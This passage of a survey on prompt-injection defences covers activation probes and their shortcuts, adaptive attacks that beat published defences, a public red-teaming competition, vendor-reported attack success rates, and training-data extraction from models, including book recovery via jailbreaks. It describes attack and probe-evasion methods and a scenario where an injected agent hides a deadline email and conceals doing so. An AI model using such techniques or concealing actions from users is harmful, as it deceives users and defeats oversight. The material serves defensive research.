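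### How TaskTracker reads activations

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker, a detector based on the idea that an injection changes what the model is preparing to do. It works as follows:

1. Give the model only the user's request, and record its activations at the last token, before it writes anything.
2. Give it the request together with the outside text, and record the activations again.
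3. Subtract the first set of numbers from the second.
4. Do this for many clean and injected texts, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups.
5. Choose a threshold, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.

If *h*<sub>before</sub> and *h*<sub>after</sub> are the two recordings, the score is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta + b), \quad \Delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

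Training adjusts the list of numbers *w* and the single number *b*, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose each recording had only two numbers, with *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −1. A harmless email that shifts the activations by (0.2, 0.1) scores σ(−0.9), or 0.29. An email containing an injection that shifts them by (1.5, −1.2) scores σ(1.7), or 0.85. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the email with the injection.

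The dataset contains more than 500,000 examples that pair a question with a paragraph, and some of the paragraphs have a second task inserted. The training tasks were ordinary questions and instructions. The test set added coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, none of which the probe had seen. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best linear probe for each of six models reached at least 0.99.

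A probe could do well on such a test simply by detecting questions. To check this, Abdelnabi and colleagues put the same questions in both groups. The injected texts contained instructions to answer the questions, while the clean texts raised and answered them in passing. On a small Phi-3 model, a probe on an early layer scored 0.577 and one on a later layer scored 0.997. The later activations therefore differ between a request to answer a question and a mere mention of it.

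TaskTracker's signal was about as strong when the model ignored the injection as when it obeyed. An alarm therefore indicates that the text contains a competing instruction, but not that an attack is succeeding. The travel office's message might set off the alarm even if the email assistant's owner had told the assistant to follow it.

The probe's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 cases, which included long documents, several languages and subtler injections. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

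### Watching where attention goes

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) monitored a different internal signal, the model's attention. A language model has hundreds of components called attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. Each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 1. When an injection succeeded, some heads shifted attention from the original instruction to the injected one, which Hung and colleagues call the distraction effect.

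Only a few heads show the effect clearly. To find them, the group took 30 random sentences, added a simple injection to each, and selected the heads whose attention to the instruction fell by a wide margin. In Llama 3 8B, these made up about 0.3% of all heads. The detector averages their attention to the instruction:

$$\text{focus score} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \text{Attn}_h(I)$$

Here *H* is the set of selected heads, and Attn<sub>*h*</sub>(*I*) is the share of attention that head *h* gives to the instruction *I*. If three heads give it 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the focus score is 0.5. If an injection lowers those shares to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score falls to 0.2, and a threshold of 0.35 would catch the injection.

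Attention Tracker's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 across five models and two sets of short, single-turn cases. Hung and colleagues concluded that attention heads chosen once would work on other kinds of data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this on agents in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* and got an average AUROC of only 0.57 on AgentDojo, close to guessing. The focus scores of clean and injected texts largely overlapped in AgentDojo's long tool outputs. The AgentDojo test had just 51 cases, but Attention Tracker also scored only 0.72 on the larger InjecAgent.

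Part of the problem is that Attention Tracker discards any head whose attention to the instruction rises during an attack. Kawasaki and Lee's replacement, AttnDA, instead weights every head by how well it separates inputs with an injection from those without. On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker scored 0.62, while AttnDA scored 0.94 when trained on examples from that benchmark and no more than 0.65 when trained on other datasets. Developers protecting an agent therefore probably need training examples from agents.

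### Probes for agents, and what they learn

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, collected such examples on a large scale. They ran open models in AgentDojo, recorded activations just before each reply, and trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, when tested on applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. These figures are somewhat inflated because the group used the same test data to pick each model's best layer.

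A probe trained on one model could also monitor another. When Qwen3-8B read transcripts from other models, its probe performed about as well as those models' own probes. A company might therefore use a small open model to monitor a closed one whose activations it cannot see.

High scores like these can come from the position and length of the text rather than from the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, followed Dong and colleagues' procedure, in which the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and make tool outputs longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It used no data from inside the model, yet its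 AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98. Testing on new applications does not reveal this problem, because the same pattern occurs there.

They therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also tested harmless notices in the attack's formatting and harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they retrained the probes with clean twins and formatted notices among the harmless examples. The table gives the median share of cases flagged across six models, at a threshold of 0.5:

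| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in attack formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Better training data removed most of the false alarms, but the retrained probe missed many plain-text attacks in new applications. The agents ignored many of the attacks it missed. Among attacks that fooled the agent in new applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80% at a stricter threshold set on the training applications. With a threshold set on each new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the retrained probe 74%. A threshold strict enough to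 leave 99% of normal traffic unflagged also leaves most clean twins unflagged, so it hides much of the shortcut's effect.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 documents contains an injection, and a probe detects 99% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of clean documents. In a million documents:

- 100 contain injections, and the probe flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

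Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. In general, if π is the share of documents with injections, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1 - \pi) F}$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms in this example to be real. A probe with a high AUROC can still have a higher false alarm rate than that, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks attacks above clean texts, not how many clean texts score above a particular threshold.

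A common remedy is to send flagged documents to a slower, more accurate second check, such as another language model. If that check also had a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both react to the same harmless phrases.

Second checks also take time. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the workload for a million tool outputs, assuming that 1% carried attacks. At the 0.5 threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check and the retrained probe would send 74,000. At one second each, the checks would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 with the retrained one. Even with the retrained probe, at most one in seven of the outputs sent for checking would carry an attack.

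### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, but not to detect injections. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Because attacks are rare, the researchers set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

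Long prompts were the hardest practical problem. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of harmful requests placed in very long prompts, because the many harmless tokens diluted the signal. An injected sentence in a long report would pose the same problem for any probe that averages this way. The group's preferred design instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts.

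The group also tried the two-stage arrangement, in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone. The margins of error were wide, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the saving is substantial because Flash processes so few of the prompts.

Probes for injection are also in use at Anthropic, which runs them on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. It is still unclear how well a probe for one product works in another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which studies probes for another kind of misuse, lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open question.

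### Acting on what the probe detects

An alarm does not stop an attack by itself. The surrounding software can respond by withholding the email or asking the owner for approval, without changing the model's processing. An intervention instead changes that processing, and therefore how the model continues.

Dong and colleagues tested one on injections. When their probe's score passed 0.5, they inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, and repeated it for the next three turns. They compared this with inserting the same warning at every turn, and with adding a safety reminder to every tool output. The first figure in each cell is the ASR on eight difficult AgentDojo settings, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack:

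| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool output | Warning at every turn | Warning after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

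The warning provided most of the protection, and the probe preserved utility by limiting when the warning appeared. For Qwen3.5-27B, the simple reminder worked almost as well as the two combined and needed no access to activations. The probe's benefit was clearer for models that the reminder protected less well.

The experiment also shows that detectable information about an injection does not necessarily affect what a model does. In many of the cases the probe flagged, the model's reasoning never mentioned the risk. In others, the reasoning mentioned it, but the model went ahead anyway.

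As a model reads, it stores intermediate numbers for each token in a cache and uses them while writing its response. CachePrune, a method from 2025, removes the parts of this cache that lead the model to treat outside text as instructions, and leaves the rest available as data. It was tested on indirect injection.

Circuit breakers, by contrast, come from research on harmful requests. Training changes activations that lead towards harmful output into ones that cannot produce it. Pant and colleagues cite a test in which a jailbreak spread over several turns still succeeded 54.2% of the time. That result is weak evidence about prompt injection, because a circuit breaker trained on dangerous requests may not react to an injection that asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding a contract.

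### Attackers who plan for the probe

An attacker who expects a probe wants to make the model obey while keeping its activations looking normal. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two handwritten attacks of this kind. In one, they presented the injection as a step in the user's task, and in the other, they told the model to lie about its new instructions. Neither attack brought the activations close to those for clean text.

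Dong and colleagues used a stronger search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote injections and kept the ones that fooled the agent. Their probes still scored 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B, but the search did not reward injections for evading the probes. A separate attack consisted of asking the model not to represent the injection internally, which is a weak substitute for optimising against the probe's score.

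Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the signal would be hard to evade because it is linked to how the model processes instructions. An attacker may also not know the user's request, which affects the activations TaskTracker compares. However, they also found that the signal is similar whether or not the model follows the injected instructions. This suggests that the signal is only loosely linked to the model's behaviour, so an injection may be able to control the model without triggering the probe. Kale and Vishwanath cite earlier work showing that attackers can optimise inputs to make activations look harmless, and they did not test their retrained probes against such attacks.

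The Gemini study also gives reason for caution, although it concerns harmful requests rather than injections. When another model disguised those requests as stories, the study's preferred probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

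## How well do the defences hold against determined attackers?

Most of the figures so far come from the people who built the defence being tested. They choose the attacks, set the budget and decide when to stop, and few have a reason to spend months trying to break it. Outside testers have done some of that work.

### Retesting published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences, using a method chosen to suit each one. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), reports success rates above 90% against most of them. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

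Three of the 12 were built-in defences: StruQ, Meta SecAlign and circuit breakers. The other nine, which also mostly failed, worked outside the model through added prompts, detectors, or checks based on a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

In all the attacks, the attacker proposes some text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. People did this by hand in some tests. In others, Nasr and colleagues used genetic search or an attacker trained through reinforcement learning.

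Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack StruQ. In each case, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts to make the defended model print a chosen phrase. It succeeded in every case they tested, usually by imitating a system prompt. StruQ's front end deletes the reserved tokens that mark a real instruction, but a passage can sound like a system prompt without containing any of them. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer the source of a text largely from its style.

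The attacking model also learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which makes a model likely to echo it but reveals little about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Circuit breakers failed in 100% of cases, though on harmful requests rather than injections. For Meta SecAlign, the group ran a search of up to 800 queries per case on 80 AgentDojo cases. They ran the same search against three models with no added defence:

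| Model | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The last column counts only the cases in which the search succeeded. Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of the Llama model above it, so comparing those two rows shows the effect of the fine-tuning. The fixed attack became much less effective, but the search still succeeded nearly every time, though it needed 23 more queries. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks best, presumably because of OpenAI's training. Even so, its 0% on the fixed attack greatly understated how often the search would succeed, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break most of the remaining cases.

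People did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both methods attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of a program. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them.

Nasr and colleagues apply a strict standard, giving the attacker ample computing power and not counting a defence as secure if a day's work on a cluster of GPUs can beat it. A defence that eventually fails can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, but this is a weak argument for one that typically fails after 37 queries.

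The assumption about the attacker's access is easier to dispute. The search uses the defended system's output after every attempt, but a stranger emailing someone else's assistant can usually see such output only by practising on their own account.

The study also came too early to cover SecPO or PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues note that training gave image classifiers real robustness only when researchers optimised new attacks inside the training loop. SecPO and OpenAI's self-play do this, unlike StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and have much better results against adaptive attacks, but those results come from their own developers.

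### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan AI tested models through a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots.

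In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

In nearly every scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent's reply also did not reveal what had happened. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it. If the agent took the action but its reply revealed it, the attack counted as a failure, so the success rates understate how often agents took harmful actions.

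Other rules made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their external filters, so the results are a fairly direct measure of the models themselves. Most models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

Every model failed against some attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think each developer's training methods matter more. This is encouraging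 for built-in defences, although comparing finished products can't identify which part of the training helped.

The organisers also tested Meta SecAlign. They saved up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, which gave 217 against Meta SecAlign and 44 against Opus 4.5, even though Meta SecAlign was tested on fewer scenarios because it can't read images. The best commercial training evidently protected models much better than the best-known published method.

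The competition was not fully independent of the companies whose models it tested. Anthropic proposed it, and several developers helped to design the scenarios. But participants saw the models under random names, so they could not favour a particular company.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The direction of transfer matters for security:

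- The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.
- None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

An attacker who practises on a free open model will therefore learn little about how to beat the most robust commercial ones. But someone who finds an attack on the most robust model can probably use it on almost any other model. Some attacks also needed little adjustment between targets. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes.

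Resistance to attack can change a lot between generations of a model, as it did with Google's Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) dates from the earlier generation, when Google's researchers were already using a language model to suggest better attacks. Attacks still succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any other model in the competition, and 45% of the saved attacks worked on it. Only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because it was added only for the rerun and nobody had adapted an attack to it.

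### Why a low rate can mislead

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. A defence that looks nearly perfect in a one-attempt test can therefore fail within an afternoon against an attacker who keeps trying.

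Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. One reason is that some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose an assistant has ten kinds of task, and attacks never succeed on nine of them but succeed in 10% of attempts on the tenth. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has succeeded on only the tenth, which is 10% of tasks instead of 63%.

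The competition shows this effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across the 37 scenarios in the main results, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13 (35%). Uneven distribution of attempts explains part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

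Attackers also learn, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in none of the 80 cases. With *p* = 0, the formula gives no chance of success after any number of attempts, yet the search succeeded in 75% of cases because each attempt drew on the ones before it.

A successful attack can be used again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly measures how hard it is to find a working attack. Once someone has found one, the chance that it works against the next user with a similar task is closer to one in two.

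### What the developers report

Indirect injection succeeded more often than direct injection in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fastest, Luna. OpenAI added injection results to it in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the average success rate for indirect attacks was highest against Sol, at 3.77%, followed by 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The rate already mentioned for GPT-Red's direct attacks was 0.05%.

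OpenAI reported in October that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect figure matters more for the email assistant. It means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two rates are comparable only if OpenAI used the same attacks. If each attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 25% of the time within ten attempts and 95% within a hundred. For the reasons above, the true figures could be well below or above those. To know the risk, a developer needs OpenAI's figure for the attack success rate at a stated number of attempts.

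Anthropic has published rates of that kind. The website SuperAlign summarises its results for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, which varied enormously with the type of work:

| Opus 4.6 agent | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, in a constrained setting | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer's screen | Off | 1 | About 18% |
| Operating a computer's screen | Off | 200 | Nearly 80% |
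| Operating a computer's screen | On | 200 | Over 50% |

If attempts on the screen-operating agent had been independent, an 18% success rate per attempt would have given an attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The measured rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so almost every attempt must have failed in some scenarios. The comparison with the coding agent is more worrying. Both agents ran on the same weights, so good training for one kind of work evidently did not protect the other. The external safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more often than not.

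Some adaptive injections still succeeded against coding agents built on later models. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for agents running on the Claude 5 generation that Anthropic released in June, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. How good this is depends on what the percentage counts. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded and all had the same chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would break 56% of scenarios. If 0.41% of scenarios had been broken by the end of the 200 attempts, the result is excellent.

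Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, from the same generation, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, its robustness fell between that of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Two hundred attempts is a small budget. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's November models. At 10,000 input tokens each, 200 attempts would cost $16, plus a charge for the model's replies. Someone hoping to steal a valuable contract could afford thousands of attempts.

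According to the same announcement, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, and Fable adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Like circuit breakers, these safeguards target dangerous requests, so an ordinary-looking injection may not trigger them. The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports handles harmful requests in agentic settings, including requests to help commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

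Google's newest models have also proved hard to attack with standard tests. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark from long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on real ones it has found. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes this as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from finding weaknesses that others miss, but its result fits what happened with GPT-5 Mini, which resisted every attack in one set and then failed against some in a better set.

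### A live email agent under attack

Willison described a public challenge in 2026 that tested a working agent, similar to the imagined email assistant, rather than a simulated mailbox. Anyone could email the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. The messages used $500 worth of tokens, about eight cents each, and Google suspended the agent's account because so many emails were arriving.

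This result is much better than early attacks on email assistants suggested. If the 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, zero successes would make a true success rate above 0.05% unlikely. But the attempts came from whoever happened to take part, so the result covers only their attacks, not the strongest possible one.

It also contrasts sharply with the 18% success rate for one attempt on the screen-operating agent, which used the same model. The two tests differed in several ways. The email agent's system prompt explicitly told it never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. Its attackers wanted one well-defined secret, and they had to work through text instead of a screen full of buttons and adverts. The two results aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most, but they are a reason not to quote a single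 success rate for a model as though it applied to every product built on it.

Willison, who had no reliable answer to prompt injection in 2022, now thinks the labs' training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. GPT-Red succeeded against the vending machine agent in OpenAI's office, which supports his caution.

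## Can training keep a model from memorising private data?

A model that resists every injection could still leak private text stored in its weights, such as old customer emails used to fine-tune the email assistant. Several training methods are designed to stop a model from storing such text in a form it can reproduce.

### Measuring memorisation

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out the test that most later work uses. They took a passage from the training data, gave the model the beginning, and let it continue with the likeliest token at each step. The passage counted as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. They ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters, and found three things that increase memorisation:

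- **Repetition:** The models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times in the training data, but did so increasingly often as the number of copies rose towards 900.
- **Model size:** A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Length of prompt:** The largest model completed 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450.

These percentages are high because the sample deliberately favoured repeated text. The largest model had memorised at least 1% of all its training data. A model can also easily complete some passages without having memorised them, such as a run of consecutive numbers. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the test passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

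An attacker usually doesn't have the first half of the secret. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) therefore tested what someone without the training data could recover from ChatGPT. The model seemed to leak almost nothing until they found a type of prompt that made it drop its conversational style and emit training text about 150 times as often. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The prompt did not work on other commercial models they tried.

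A model asked to write an email address will nearly always produce something that looks like one, but it may have invented the address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only addresses that appear in the training data. GPT-J-6B, the largest of the GPT-Neo models, had trained on the published emails of the energy company Enron. Given 5,000 nearly empty prompts, it produced 374 addresses that appear in those emails.

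### When a match is evidence

A model can correctly complete a short stretch of text without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, estimated how often this happens by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. The model completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. When it had to complete 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later ones, which turned out to contain text the model had seen in training.

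A model can also memorise a passage without any realistic chance of revealing it. One study compared how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to produce each part of *The Da Vinci Code* with how likely it was to produce text from a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the novel word for word. Some memorised passages had a probability of around 10<sup>−21</sup> per attempt. At a thousand attempts a second, producing one of them would probably take longer than the age of the universe.

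The smaller number better reflects the immediate privacy risk. The larger one still matters to a developer who publishes the model's weights, because a better extraction method might recover text that repeated sampling cannot.

### Recovering books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue. If the continuation roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak that submits many randomly altered versions of a request until the model complies with one.

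They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
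| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most runs recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a control, the group tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it. The table isn't a ranking of the models, because the group used different settings for each model, choosing the settings that recovered the most text.

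The safeguards mostly delayed the extraction. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the group recovered more by starting again at each chapter and repeating requests that the model had refused. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude sometimes refused to go on. The group avoided most of these interruptions by changing the settings and the length of each answer.

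Famous novels are a poor substitute for private mail, because copies and quotations of them are all over the internet and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. A customer's complaint may appear in the training data only once. Researchers use books because they can check the results. The experiment shows that refusals don't reliably protect memorised text, but it provides little evidence of how much private text a model has memorised.

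### Hidden by training, still in the weights

Fine-tuning can undo the refusals. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced text from novels that were not in the fine-tuning data, including some by authors whose work was not in that data. Liu and colleagues report recovering up to 85–90% of a book.

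Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure is much too high. It counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, although researchers normally require about 37 words. The prompts also included summaries drawn from the book itself, so a model could assemble a short match from the names and events in them. Cooper notes that GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* even after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, although its longest exact passage was only 18 words. He also wanted a test on books published after the models were trained, to show how high the score can go without memorisation.

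Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. A version of the paper that breaks the results down by length supports both sides. When the models were trained on one author and tested on another, 76.6% of the matched text came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from runs of 50 or more. But for *Coraline*, GPT-4o's long runs covered 68.9% of the book.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B at different stages of its training, using the same generous score. The base model scored up to 92.0%. After the developer trained it to follow instructions, it scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. After further fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, it scored between 49.7% and 80.3%. The exact percentages are unreliable, but such a large fall and recovery would be hard to explain if the instruction training had erased the text. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore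 can't rely on refusals to prevent leaks of private data. It has to limit the private data the model stores or remove it afterwards.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. Let *D* be a training set and *D*′ the same set with one record blanked out. Training involves randomness, so a training procedure *M* could produce many different models from either set. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

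$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. For instance, *S* could be all the models that would reveal a particular customer's account number. The inequality limits how much more likely such a model becomes when the customer's record is included. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small extra allowance that the multiplying factor doesn't cover.

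Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Since *e*<sup>2</sup> is about 7.4, training on a record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times what it would be without the record, plus δ. If a record contains a random nine-digit account number, a model trained without the record would have a 1 in a billion chance of producing the number in a single attempt. With the record included, the chance is at most about 7.5 in a billion, of which δ contributes 0.1.

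The same factor provides little protection when a secret is easy to guess. If the model could already guess a customer's home town correctly 10% of the time from other information, the guarantee would allow that rate to rise to 74%.

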